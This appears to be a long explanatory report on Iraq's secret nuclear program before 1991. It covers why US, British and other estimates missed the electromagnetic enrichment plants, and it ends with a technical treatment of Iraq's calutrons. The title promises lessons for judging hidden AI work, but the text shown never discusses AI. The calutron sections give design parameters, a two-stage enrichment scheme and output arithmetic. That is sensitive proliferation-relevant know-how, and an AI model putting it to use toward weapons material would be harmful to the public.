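# Iraq's Nuclear Program before 1991: Why Outside Estimates Fell Short, and What That Implies for Judging Hidden AI Work

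## Background: enrichment, safeguards and Iraq's path to 1991

Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons program from the early 1980s until January 1991, when the American-led bombing campaign of the Gulf War stopped it. Outside governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb, but they thought it was still years away from one and saw no central body running the effort. Inspectors who arrived after the war found that a central body had been pursuing several ways of making bomb material at once, including one that nobody outside Iraq had been looking for.

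The program's size depends on who is counted as part of it. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), by two former members of the inspection teams, estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and a cost of perhaps $5–10 billion over ten years. *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* (Dillon and Baute, 2001), by two successive leaders of the nuclear inspections, gives the cost only as more than $3 billion. *Nuclear*, a chapter of the 2004 report by the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the American invasion of 2003, gives the final workforce as "several thousand personnel". The larger headcount presumably includes construction and factory workers. Even the lowest figures would be enormous for a laboratory project.

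### Why the material is the hard part

The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* divides making a nuclear weapon into two tasks: obtaining the explosive material and building a device that sets off a chain reaction in it. The second task, called weaponization, is difficult, but obtaining the material is usually what delays a country. In *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, Albright (1997) judged that if Iraq had every other component ready, it could finish a bomb within a few weeks of receiving the material from abroad. He cites a CIA estimate that Iraq would need five to seven years if it had to make the material itself, starting again after the war. Outside estimates of how soon a country could have a bomb are therefore mostly estimates of when it will have the material.

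That material has to be fissile, meaning that its atoms split when struck by neutrons and release more neutrons, which split further atoms. In a large enough or dense enough lump, this chain reaction becomes an explosion in about a millionth of a second. The two materials used in practice are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and neither occurs naturally in usable form.

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium with 20 percent or more uranium-235 counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons usually use about 90 percent. The two kinds of atom behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so most enrichment methods rely on their difference in mass, which is little more than 1 percent.

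Iraq tried at least five enrichment methods. Its main choice was electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions and the lighter ions follow a tighter curve. A gas centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. Gaseous diffusion forces the same gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. Iraqi scientists also worked on lasers tuned to one isotope, and on chemical exchange, which uses the very slight chemical difference between isotopes.

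Enrichment percentages understate how much of the effort goes into the early stages. Natural uranium holds about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4 percent enrichment, roughly the level used in power reactors, the ratio is 24 to one, so more than four fifths of the unwanted atoms are gone. Low-enriched uranium, though useless in a bomb, is therefore a valuable starting point for making HEU. Dillon and Baute estimate that 4 percent feed would have more than tripled the HEU output of Iraq's electromagnetic plants. For the same reason, a country with a civilian enrichment plant is most of the way to having a military one.

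Dillon and Baute equate about 20 kilograms of HEU with one implosion weapon, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of metal until it is dense enough to explode. Davis and Kay give a similar figure, counting 15 to 30 kilograms as one or two bombs. The simpler gun design, which fires one piece of uranium into another, needs far more. The Hiroshima bomb was of this type and held about 64 kilograms. Twenty kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent contain 18.6 kilograms of uranium-235, so even a plant that lost nothing would have to process more than two and a half tonnes of natural uranium. Iraq had no great difficulty getting raw uranium. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq bought large quantities abroad between 1979 and 1982 and reported only some of the purchases.

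In a reactor, uranium-238 in or around the core absorbs neutrons and turns, in stages, into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can then dissolve the irradiated uranium and extract the plutonium. They have to do this step, called reprocessing, behind heavy shielding because of the radiation. A bomb needs only several kilograms of plutonium. But a reactor is hard to hide because it is large, gives off heat and needs regular fuel, and Iraq had to get its reactor from a foreign supplier with its own technicians.

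### What Iraq had promised

Iraq had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) by the end of the 1960s. A member without nuclear weapons promises never to make or acquire them, and agrees to put its nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In exchange, the member can expect access to civilian technology. The treaty allows enrichment as long as the state declares the material and uses it peacefully.

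Safeguards work like an audit. The state reports what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit, count fuel elements, check seals and cameras, and compare the results with the state's records. This should reveal a shortfall in the declared material, but not a second stock that was never declared, unless somebody goes looking for it, and before 1991 nobody did. Davis and Kay stress that safeguards covered declared material, not whole facilities. The IAEA had the authority to call for a special inspection but had never used it, and there is no record that any NPT member had asked for one in Iraq or supplied information that would have justified it.

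Within those limits, the system did protect important material. Iraq's research reactors ran on highly enriched fuel from the Soviet Union and France, and Dillon and Baute report that this stock appeared intact when inspectors checked it in May 1991. Iraq had built its enrichment program separately and had not declared it.

### From Tuwaitha to the Gulf War

The Iraqi program grew out of the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Center, just south of Baghdad, where the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission opened a small Soviet-supplied research reactor in 1968. Saddam Hussein headed the commission from 1973 to 1979, while he was vice president, and sponsored its purchases of French and Italian equipment.

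The largest purchase was the Osirak reactor. Iraq had asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that would have yielded enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. France refused, but in 1975 agreed to supply a research reactor that was much worse at making plutonium. Saddam said publicly that September that the deal was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have produced each year were about 1 kilogram from the CIA, 2 from Iraq's own scientists, 4 from the French and 8 from the Israelis. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in under two minutes.

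Whether the raid worked is still in dispute. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, credited it with a delay of up to 15 years. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best argued, says the loss of the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, where it met supply, scientific and engineering problems it could not solve, and it had no bomb in 1991. Reiter disagrees. He argues that French technicians worked at Osirak every day and could hardly have missed the roughly 1,200 movements of radioactive rods needed to produce one bomb's worth of plutonium, and that France would then have cut off the fuel. By his figures, the program grew from 400 scientists to 7,000 after the raid, with no foreigners watching. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had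 not existed before, but also pushed that program onto a harder and slower technical route. This seems the most persuasive reading, since the two effects are compatible. The Iraqi testimony still calls for some caution, because the officials who told inspectors that the secret enrichment program was a response to the bombing had an obvious interest in blaming Israel for it.

The raid on Osirak also affected the people watching Iraq. Braut-Hegghammer warns in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), a policy brief for the journal *International Security*, that such strikes can give outsiders a false sense of security. CIA analysts, however, wrote in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that the attack was a significant setback but had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

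In September 1981, soon after the raid, Saddam brought back Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, a British-trained physicist whom the regime had jailed in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. Jaffar went on to lead the nuclear program. He argued against leaving the NPT in protest, and Reiter quotes him as saying, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Iraq stayed in the treaty, and IAEA inspectors kept visiting Tuwaitha, where they could confirm that Osirak had been destroyed.

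In January 1982 a new Office of Studies and Development within Iraq's atomic energy commission took charge of enrichment research. It never had more than several hundred staff. For most of the war with Iran, which had begun in September 1980, the work did not go beyond experiments and prototypes. Iraq also tried to replace Osirak, first by seeking a reactor from France and then by designing its own. The Iraqi design never got past the study phase. According to *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of IAEA findings by the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq let the project lapse in mid-1988 because the electromagnetic program had priority for resources.

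In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build an industrial EMIS plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and decided to build a copy at Ash Sharqat, further up the Tigris. Iraq later told inspectors that it formally decided in 1988 to build nuclear weapons, with the first one due by the summer of 1991. Albright points out that many of the necessary activities were already under way. In August 1988, as the war with Iran ended, construction began at Al Atheer, the site meant for designing and assembling the bomb.

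In November 1988 most of the program moved from the atomic energy commission to the new Ministry of Industry and Military Industrialization under Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law. In January 1989 it received the cover name Petrochemical Project 3, or PC-3, under Jaffar's leadership. PC-3 brought together the groups responsible for electromagnetic enrichment, engineering and administrative support, and weaponization. The centrifuge team had broken away in August 1987 and answered directly to Kamel, although some accounts, including Dillon and Baute's, still count it as one of PC-3's groups. Outside observers had failed to see that the program was centrally coordinated.

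Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo. Later that month the Iraqi leadership ordered a crash program to make one bomb from the safeguarded reactor fuel. The program was behind schedule when the air war began in mid-January 1991 and bombs hit Tuwaitha, Tarmiya and most of the other main sites. Iraq had not yet made enough material of its own for a weapon. According to FAS's summary of its findings, the IAEA saw no indication that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material.

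### Resolution 687

The war left Saddam's government in power, and the ceasefire terms had to deal with any weapons and weapons programs it might still have. The UN Security Council set those terms in *Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April. Iraq had to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. The nuclear terms went well beyond the NPT. Iraq had to renounce nuclear weapons, weapon-usable material, and the components, research and factories that supported them. Within 15 days it had to declare the location, amount and type of everything in these categories. It had to place its weapon-usable material under the exclusive control of the IAEA and let inspectors see, remove or destroy the rest. A ban on importing Iraqi goods, including oil, would stay in force until the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this.

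The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the resolution created, handled inspections of the chemical, biological and missile programs under the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus. The IAEA set up an Action Team to inspect the nuclear program, with UNSCOM's assistance. UNSCOM could also name sites that Iraq had not declared for the IAEA to inspect, which removed the central weakness of ordinary safeguards. It could choose these sites using intelligence from member states, including satellite and aerial images and agents' reports. Davis and Kay write that before the war no one would have offered the IAEA such information, and the agency would probably have turned it down.

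Iraq first declared under the resolution that it had no such nuclear assets. The IAEA replied that Tuwaitha and its highly enriched fuel qualified, and asked for a second declaration. That declaration was fairly accurate about what outsiders already knew, but it left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat and Al Atheer. The first nuclear inspection began on 15 May 1991.

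## What governments and experts estimated before the war

On 24 April 1991, three weeks before the first inspection, an official from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) briefed a congressional subcommittee on what American intelligence had believed about Iraq's nuclear work. He also chaired the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee (JAEIC), through which the American agencies agreed on their judgments of foreign nuclear programs. According to his notes, DIA's *Talking points for briefing to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (1991), the agencies knew of only two places with nuclear activity in 1989 and 1990, Tuwaitha and the Al Qaim phosphate mine, where Iraq recovered uranium as a by-product. His list for Tuwaitha included reactors, laboratories and a possible reprocessing facility, but nothing for enriching uranium.

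### The American estimates

American analysts once openly acknowledged how little evidence they had. The foreword to the CIA's interagency memorandum *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs, and Options* (1979) describes its evidence as fragmentary and mostly ambiguous, and its judgments as "largely speculative".

By the end of the 1980s, intelligence agencies were estimating when Iraq might have a nuclear device. DIA's *Iraqi Military Developments Through 1992*, apparently written in 1989, describes Iraq as actively pursuing nuclear weapons research. DIA thought a device unlikely before the mid to late 1990s because Iraq lacked technical expertise and a ready supply of fissile material.

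In November 1989, the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their formal joint assessment. They judged that Iraq "probably could develop a nuclear device by the mid-to-late 1990s" with foreign technical assistance, as quoted in the DIA notes. The only dissent in the notes came from the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Department of Energy, which put the earliest date in the late 1990s, even with assistance. The agencies also judged that Iraq might have a weapon in two to four years if it had substantial foreign assistance and a secret source of weapons-grade material, but they thought this "highly unlikely".

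In early 1990, Western authorities uncovered and stopped Iraqi attempts to buy centrifuge parts from German and Swiss suppliers. A sting operation at Heathrow airport exposed an attempt to get capacitors suited to firing nuclear detonators. The JAEIC chairman told Congress that he considered the capacitors the first "direct" evidence that Iraq was trying to design a nuclear weapon.

The invasion of Kuwait that August raised a narrower question, whether Iraq could build a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel. A JAEIC paper of November 1990 judged that Iraq probably did not yet have a workable design, but did have enough safeguarded material for at least one device and the equipment to extract the HEU. Despite the new evidence about centrifuges and capacitors, the agencies kept the date from their 1989 estimate, assuming no crash program.

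*Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the report by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman's presidential commission, explains the American judgment of that month. Analysts had detected no formal, coordinated nuclear weapons program, and they concluded that Iraq would probably not have a weapon until the late 1990s. By then, PC-3 had existed under that name for almost two years. The commission's "late 1990s" is slightly later than the "mid-to-late 1990s" that JAEIC had just reaffirmed, so the commission may have been paraphrasing loosely or describing a different paper.

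After the war, American estimates of when Iraq could build a bomb did not move any earlier. In March 1991 the CIA's Office of Scientific and Weapons Research completed a study of where Iraq's weapons programs had stood on 15 January, just before the bombing. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the study found that Iraq probably had the capability to develop nuclear weapons in the late 1990s, if it could also acquire foreign technology in secret. American analysts had by then identified several suspect sites outside Tuwaitha. At the April briefing, shortly before the inspections began, the JAEIC chairman went further and said that the damage had pushed a bomb made from material Iraq produced itself "back to the next century".

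### The British timeline, step by step

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which issues the government's agreed intelligence assessments, set out its reasoning in more detail. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually known as the Butler Review after its chairman, quotes the assessment of 27 September 1990 at length. The JIC gave three minimum times, all on the condition that Iraq received no significant outside help. Adding them up from the date of the assessment gives this schedule:

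| Step | JIC's minimum | Earliest completion |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a capability to produce fissile material | 3 years | September 1993 |
| Produce enough weapons-grade material for one device | 1 year | September 1994 |
| Produce enough for three or four weapons | 1 year or more | September 1995 |

The JIC itself stated only the last date, as "1995 at the earliest".

The British were more worried than the Americans. The NIE estimated the mid-to-late 1990s, assuming Iraq would have foreign technical help, while the JIC estimated 1995, assuming it would have no significant help. The two estimates are not fully comparable, because the JIC gave minimum times and the American agencies gave a probable date, but the British warning would still have seemed more urgent to anyone who read both.

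The first step, finishing a plant, takes up three of the four years before Iraq has material for a device, so the estimate depends mostly on that step. If Iraq had needed only one more year to finish a plant, and the other steps had stayed the same, it would have had material for one device in September 1992 and for a small stockpile in 1993. Halving the second step instead would have saved only six months.

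The three-year figure was for a centrifuge plant. The JIC assumed that Iraq was using only centrifuges, which the Committee of Privy Counsellors says was later shown to be incorrect. The Iraq Inquiry, the later British public inquiry into the 2003 war, repeats the point in its account of the assessment.

Three years was not a slow schedule for centrifuges. In *Testimony* to the Senate Armed Services Committee that November, Gary Milhollin (1990), director of the Wisconsin Project, said Iraq had the blueprints and was running a handful of machines experimentally. He estimated that it would need about a thousand to make one bomb's worth of HEU a year, and saw "a huge technological chasm" between having the blueprints and running that many machines. The JIC schedule also had Iraq going from one weapon's worth of material to three or four in about a year, which would take two or three thousand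 machines on Milhollin's figure. But the JIC had based its schedule on a centrifuge plant when it should have been timing the electromagnetic plant at Tarmiya, for which Iraq had hired a contractor in 1987.

The September schedule omits weaponization and covers only how soon Iraq would have the material, which makes sense if the other components would be ready by then. In its next assessment, on 4 December, the JIC kept the same total but now described the fourth year as the time Iraq would need to turn its material into a weapon. The committee said it had "no intelligence that would cause us to change our assessment".

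The JIC revised its estimate after the war. On 3 October 1991, soon after inspectors had found a large collection of Iraqi documents, it concluded that Iraq could have produced a first weapon by 1993 if its program had not been interrupted. The Committee of Privy Counsellors counts this as at least two years earlier than the prewar assessment, apparently comparing it with 1995, when the JIC had expected a small stockpile. The correction is somewhat smaller when measured from September 1994, the earliest estimated date for Iraq to have enough material for one device.

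### The shortcut through reactor fuel

Both governments knew that Iraq might not have to wait for an enrichment plant, because its reactor fuel already contained HEU. Milhollin told the Senate that Iraq had 12.4 kilograms of French-supplied uranium enriched to 93 percent and about ten kilograms of Soviet-supplied uranium enriched to 80 percent. Together these contained about 19.5 kilograms of uranium-235. One implosion weapon takes about 18.6 kilograms, so Iraq had enough for one bomb, with very little to spare for losses in processing.

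The French fuel was an alloy of uranium and aluminum, sealed between aluminum plates. Iraqi chemists would have had to break down the alloy to recover the uranium. Because the fuel was lightly irradiated, they would also have had to work behind shielding, or in relays to limit each worker's dose. The total amount of uranium was far too small for a gun-type bomb, so Iraq would have needed the more difficult implosion design. Milhollin saw no clear evidence that Iraq had mastered it.

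The JIC had considered this route in September. Iraq would have to divert the safeguarded material and recover unburnt uranium from the fuel, and it would already need to be far along with the explosives and firing system. "If and only if all of these conditions were met", and if reprocessing had begun at the time of the invasion, the JIC found it "conceivable" that Iraq could have one untested weapon, with a yield of about 20 kilotons, by the end of 1990. There were some indications that Saddam had authorized such a project, but the committee judged the technical difficulties to be "virtually insurmountable in the short time available".

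IAEA inspectors checked the fuel in November and found it in place, so the JIC's December assessment counted the time Iraq would need from that inspection. If Iraq diverted the fuel immediately, it might have a single untested device by mid-1991 "in ideal circumstances", but the committee still thought the technical problems too great for Iraq to manage this. The only other quick route was to obtain material or a finished weapon from abroad, and the JIC did not think any country was likely to supply either.

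The JIC was right about the general idea of the crash program, including its use of safeguarded fuel. Iraq's leaders had ordered such a program in August. The British doubted it could succeed in time, and in January 1991 it was running late.

### Alarm in public

In late November 1990, President George H. W. Bush and his senior officials began describing an Iraqi bomb as an urgent danger. Bush told American troops in Saudi Arabia on Thanksgiving that each passing day brought Saddam "one step closer to realizing his goal of a nuclear weapons arsenal". His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that letting the embargo run its course raised the possibility of a nuclear-armed Iraq. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said it was "only a matter of time" before Saddam had nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them.

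Milhollin, who quoted these remarks to the Senate, traced them to a recent Special National Intelligence Estimate. In it, officials reportedly predicted that a crash program could produce a crude device in as little as six months to a year. Experts inside and outside government had previously estimated five to ten years. Milhollin asked why the administration had revised its assessment just as it was under pressure to justify a huge deployment of troops, and he accused it of misleading the public.

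He had good reason to be suspicious, but the analysts had probably not replaced one estimate with the other. *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, a 1991 press report, describes them as having held both views. They thought Iraq might be able to build one crude device in less than a year under a crash program, but was five to ten years from being able to produce more. The JAEIC paper also pairs a section on the reactor fuel with a reaffirmed long-term estimate, and the JIC's assessment has the same structure. The short estimate covered what Iraq could do with fuel it already had if everything went well, and the long one covered when it could make its own.

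The public statements mostly left out the conditions. Cheney came closest to stating them when he said in a television interview that Saddam could have "a crude device" within a year if he seized the French fuel. A listener who heard only that Iraq might have a bomb within a year would not have known that this meant one untested device, made from fuel that inspectors had just counted. The timeline also mattered for policy, because there was time to see whether the embargo would force Iraq out of Kuwait if a bomb was five to ten years away, but much less reason to wait if it was six months away.

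A year earlier the administration had treated Iraq's nuclear ambitions far more calmly. The Los Angeles Times' *New Documents Show Bush Aides Favored Helping Iraq* (1992), drawing on classified documents from late 1989, around the time of the NIE, reports that the State Department and the National Security Council urged Bush to continue federal loan guarantees for Iraq despite evidence that it was stealing technology to make bomb-grade uranium. A month later Bush waived a legal ban so that the Export-Import Bank could extend guarantees for Iraqi purchases of American goods. By November 1990 the long-term estimate had not changed, but Iraq had occupied Kuwait, which made even a remote chance of a quick bomb worth planning for, and also useful to anyone arguing for war.

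Milhollin did not think a quick bomb was a realistic danger. He argued that diverting the fuel would reveal Iraq's intentions and invite an attack before Iraq could finish the bomb. He also thought it would be an act of desperation to threaten countries that could destroy Baghdad with their own bombs when Iraq had only a single untested one. The administration seemed to assume that Iraq would act between the six-monthly inspections, but the IAEA's director of safeguards had told Milhollin that the agency would inspect monthly if Baghdad asked. Milhollin's argument is weakest here, because an Iraqi government planning to divert the fuel would have had no reason to ask for more inspections.

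Deputy Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger, however, said the administration had information about "substantial, unsafeguarded nuclear activity going on in Iraq". Milhollin could not tell whether this meant the known centrifuge work or bomb material bought abroad, and he demanded that the government publish whatever evidence it had. Eagleburger's description closely fit the electromagnetic program discovered later, but nothing in the declassified estimates suggests that he knew about it.

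### What outside experts thought

Independent experts mostly shared the governments' long-term view. Milhollin accepted the estimate of five to ten years and thought Iraq could build a bomb even if the embargo lasted indefinitely. According to FAS, the general belief in early 1990 was that Iraq was unlikely to succeed before 1995 without significant foreign support. A New York Times report, summarized in the Institute for Palestine Studies' chronology entry *Saturday, November 17, 1990*, cited American, British and Israeli intelligence experts who thought Iraq could begin making nuclear weapons within ten years.

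This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Milhollin took his figure from American intelligence reports and the newspaper quoted intelligence experts from three allied countries. The outsiders and the governments were also watching the same centrifuge purchases.

Some specialists were even more skeptical. Green Left's *Does Iraq have the bomb?*, a 1991 newspaper article, quotes a German centrifuge expert named Stemmler calling media claims that Iraq was a year from a bomb "ridiculous". He said that in 1988–89 Iraq had between five and fifteen very good centrifuge designers, but few technical support staff and none of the uranium gas that centrifuges need. His judgment about centrifuges was well informed, but it could not show how close Iraq was to a bomb by other means.

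Israeli estimates of the time Iraq needed were shorter. In August 1990 the Los Angeles Times (1990) quoted Gerald Steinberg, a professor at Bar-Ilan University, who thought Iraq could have a nuclear weapons capability in as little as three years. He described "an all-out effort at development facilities spread around Iraq", when American intelligence knew of two sites. But intelligence sources in Israel told the newspaper that Iraq was trying to build a centrifuge, so the Israelis do not seem to have known about the electromagnetic plants either.

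A much more alarming Israeli claim came out in late November. *Iraq's Nuclear Program*, a Washington Institute policy brief by former Pentagon official Marvin Feuerwerger, mentions a Washington Times report of it. According to the newspaper, the Special National Intelligence Estimate cited Israeli intelligence that Iraq had already assembled a basic weapon. The claim was third-hand by the time it reached the public, and inspectors' findings after the war contradicted it.

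Feuerwerger's own estimate was conventional. He thought Iraq could use the French uranium to build a primitive device, deliverable by truck, within a few months, and was still several years from a sophisticated capability. But he put unusual stress on what nobody outside the Iraqi leadership knew, including whether Pakistan had bought equipment on Iraq's behalf. He warned that it would be dangerous to underestimate Iraq again because its chemical weapons and missiles had already surprised Western experts, a reason that applied whichever machines Iraq was building.

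## The electromagnetic separation plants

While foreign analysts were estimating when Iraq could finish a centrifuge plant, Iraq was installing machines at Tarmiya that separated uranium isotopes with magnets. The United States had used this method to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and had given it up soon after the war. American physicists named the machine the calutron, after the University of California, where Ernest Lawrence built the prototype. UN inspectors usually called it a separator.

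### How a separator works

The feed is uranium tetrachloride, a solid compound of uranium and chlorine. An ion source heats it into a vapor and knocks an electron off each uranium atom, leaving an ion with one positive charge. About 35,000 volts then pull the ions through a narrow slit into a vacuum tank between the poles of a large electromagnet, where the magnetic field bends their path into a circle. The radius of the circle is

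r = √(2mV/q) / B

where m is the mass of the ion, V the voltage, q the ion's charge and B the strength of the field. Only the mass differs between the two isotopes. Uranium-238 is almost 1.3 percent heavier than uranium-235, and because the radius grows with the square root of the mass, its circle is about 0.63 percent larger.

Iraq's main separators had a beam radius of 1.2 meters, which requires a magnetic field of about 0.35 tesla at 35,000 volts. The radii of the two isotopes' circles then differ by about 7.6 millimeters. In the simplest design, the collectors sit half a turn from the source. The ions have crossed the full diameter of the circle at that point, so the gap between the isotopes is twice the difference in radii, or about 15 millimeters.

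Two graphite pockets catch the ions, one for each isotope. At the end of a run, operators open the tank, take out the pockets and extract the uranium from the graphite chemically. They also wash the ion source and the tank lining, because much of the uranium never reaches a pocket. Then they put in new feed and pump the air out again. Output therefore depends heavily on availability, the share of time a separator is running.

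The ions leave the slit at different angles, so each isotope lands in a smear instead of a sharp line. Gsponer and Hurni (1995), in *Iraq's calutrons*, calculate that in a uniform magnetic field the smear becomes as wide as the gap between the isotopes once the ions spread by more than 6.4 degrees to either side. A strong beam is hard to keep that narrow, so operators who strengthen the beam get a less pure product. Gsponer and Hurni put the maximum enrichment from one pass through a production machine at 10 to 20 percent uranium-235.

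Iraq designed its large separators, with a beam radius of 1,200 millimeters, to enrich uranium to 12 percent uranium-235. Chemists would then convert the product back into uranium tetrachloride and feed it to smaller separators, with a beam radius of 600 millimeters, to reach 93 percent. The small separators had much less material to process, but the separation was harder. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and uranium enriched to 12 percent has about seven, so the large separators had to keep out about 95 percent of the uranium-238. The small ones had to keep out about 99 percent of what was left.

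### Why Iraq chose an old method

Jaffar told inspectors that the government had preferred enrichment to another reactor because the investment would leave Iraq with factories and trained staff it could use for other things. He was still denying any military purpose at the time, so this can hardly have been the main reason. His team's reasons for choosing EMIS over other kinds of enrichment are easier to believe because they fit what Iraq had and what it could buy.

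Iraq had cheap electricity, and Davis and Kay point to its large hydroelectric capacity, which lay idle much of the time. It could also draw on published instructions. The United States had released the research reports of its wartime calutron project between 1949 and 1952, and more specialized ones from 1955, because it believed no country would ever use the method to make uranium in quantity. The equipment was also fairly easy to get, because any physics laboratory might order the vacuum parts, electronics and machine tools, and no export controls covered them. The Iraqis said they had decided against gaseous diffusion partly because they did not think they could get the supplies for it without attracting attention.

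Jaffar's background probably mattered too. He had worked as a particle physicist in Britain and at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, where ion sources, large magnets and vacuum systems are standard equipment. Gsponer and Hurni think he had a well-studied design ready by the time Osirak's destruction made enrichment the priority. They also say calutrons required much less foreign expertise than centrifuges.

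Another attraction of EMIS was that Iraq could start with a few machines and add others as its factories delivered them. One large separator enriches uranium to 12 percent in a single pass, whereas a centrifuge enriches it only slightly, so a centrifuge plant needs long chains of machines before it makes anything useful. Davis and Kay also note that EMIS could finish enriching material that another process had partly enriched, as it had in the Manhattan Project.

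Electromagnetic separation required an enormous amount of machinery for a small output. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Americans ran 864 large calutrons and 288 smaller ones, which together produced about 6 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a month in the first half of 1945. That record largely explains why foreign analysts had dismissed the method.

### What Iraq improved

Iraq planned to use far fewer machines than Oak Ridge and get more from each one. According to Gsponer and Hurni, the main change was in the magnets. Two Swedish physicists, Nils Svartholm and Kai Siegbahn, had shown in 1946 that a magnetic field that weakens toward the outside focuses the beam in two directions instead of one. With such a field, the gap between the isotopes doubles while the blurring of each beam grows by only a third, so the machine separates them one and a half times as well. It can also handle a stronger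 beam. Iraq produced this field with simple cone-shaped magnet poles that sloped at about 8 degrees.

Gsponer and Hurni worked from published drawings and photographs, so some of their account is guesswork. They infer that Iraq gave up part of this improvement to get more output. With the magnets close together, the hall at Tarmiya could have held 120 of them and separated the isotopes as well as the Swedish design allows. Iraq planned 70, set further apart, which left room for several ion sources side by side in each tank. By their estimate, this allowed 75 percent more beams in the same hall but made the product less pure.

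Iraqi engineers also improved the controls, using microprocessors, fiber-optic links and computer-assisted manufacturing to make the separators more reliable and shorten the turnaround between runs. Davis and Kay write that these changes and some good engineering raised the operating time above 50 percent. But they also report 15 to 25 percent for a separator at Tarmiya, so the higher figure must describe the design or the prototypes.

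None of the refinements to electromagnetic separation since the 1940s was a breakthrough. Gsponer and Hurni stress that each brought at most a twofold improvement, though several together could add up to more.

### The output on paper

A beam's current measures how many ions it carries per second, and therefore how much uranium. Iraq designed its ion sources for 150 milliamperes, which is about 9.4 × 10¹⁷ ions a second, or 32 grams of uranium a day. With natural uranium as the feed, 0.23 grams of that is uranium-235. The design assumed that each beam would run 55 percent of the time, so one beam would carry about 46 grams of uranium-235 a year.

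Each large separator was to have four of these beams. The IAEA's *Rapport sur la quatrième inspection effectuée en Iraq par l'AIEA* (1991), which covers a visit in July and August 1991, says that Iraq had designed a quadruple ion source for the 1,200-millimeter machine. Gsponer and Hurni also count four sources of 150 milliamperes. The weight of the feed suggests that each separator had its own four sources, although one sentence in the IAEA report could mean that the eight separators at Tarmiya shared a single quadruple source. Each separator took 6 kilograms of uranium tetrachloride per run, and the cylinders of feed for the ion sources weighed 1.5 kilograms each, so a run would take four cylinders.

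Iraq's own numbers also point to four beams in each large separator. Its ambassador to the UN, Al-Anbari (1991), in *Lettre datée du 7 août 1991, adressée au Secrétaire général*, gave the design output of a large separator as 14.5 grams of uranium-235 a month, contained in 2 kilograms of uranium. The French text gives the 2 kilograms as a yearly figure, but the United Nations translation into Spanish gives it as monthly. Only the monthly figure makes sense, because 2 kilograms of natural uranium contains about 14.5 grams of uranium-235. Four beams of 150 milliamperes, running 55 percent of the time, would carry 2.1 kilograms a month, while a single beam would carry about half a kilogram.

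A separator with four beams yields a little over 180 grams of uranium-235 a year, so 70 separators yield about 12.8 kilograms. Al-Anbari's figure for the plant was 12.2 kilograms. At 93 percent enrichment, these amounts would make 13 to 14 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about two thirds of what one implosion weapon needs.

The published estimates are higher. The IAEA inspectors calculated 15 kilograms of HEU a year from 90 separators, but 20 of those were small ones that would have purified the uranium-235 from the large separators without adding to it. Al-Anbari asked the agency to correct its reports. He had an obvious interest in making the plant look smaller, but the arithmetic supports his correction, which is small. Davis and Kay's range of 15 to 30 kilograms for Tarmiya is harder to explain. Even if all 70 large separators had run every hour of the year at full current, they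 would have produced only about 25 kilograms of HEU from natural uranium.

All these figures are upper limits, because they assume that every uranium-235 ion in the beam ends up in the right pocket and stays there. Al-Anbari assumed this too, since he expected a separator to collect 121 grams of product a month at 12 percent, which contains all 14.5 grams of the uranium-235 in the beam. In a real machine, leftover gas in the tank scatters some ions, stray beams hit the walls, and arriving ions knock out uranium already in the pocket. Washing the tank recovers much of this uranium as feed, but it has to be separated again. The small separators would in turn have lost some of the enriched product in the same way.

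During the war, Oak Ridge averaged about 83 grams of weapons-grade uranium a year for each large calutron, with some of its feed already enriched by the gaseous diffusion plant. At that rate, Iraq's 70 large separators would have made just under 6 kilograms a year. Iraq was counting on its improved machines to produce more than twice as much.

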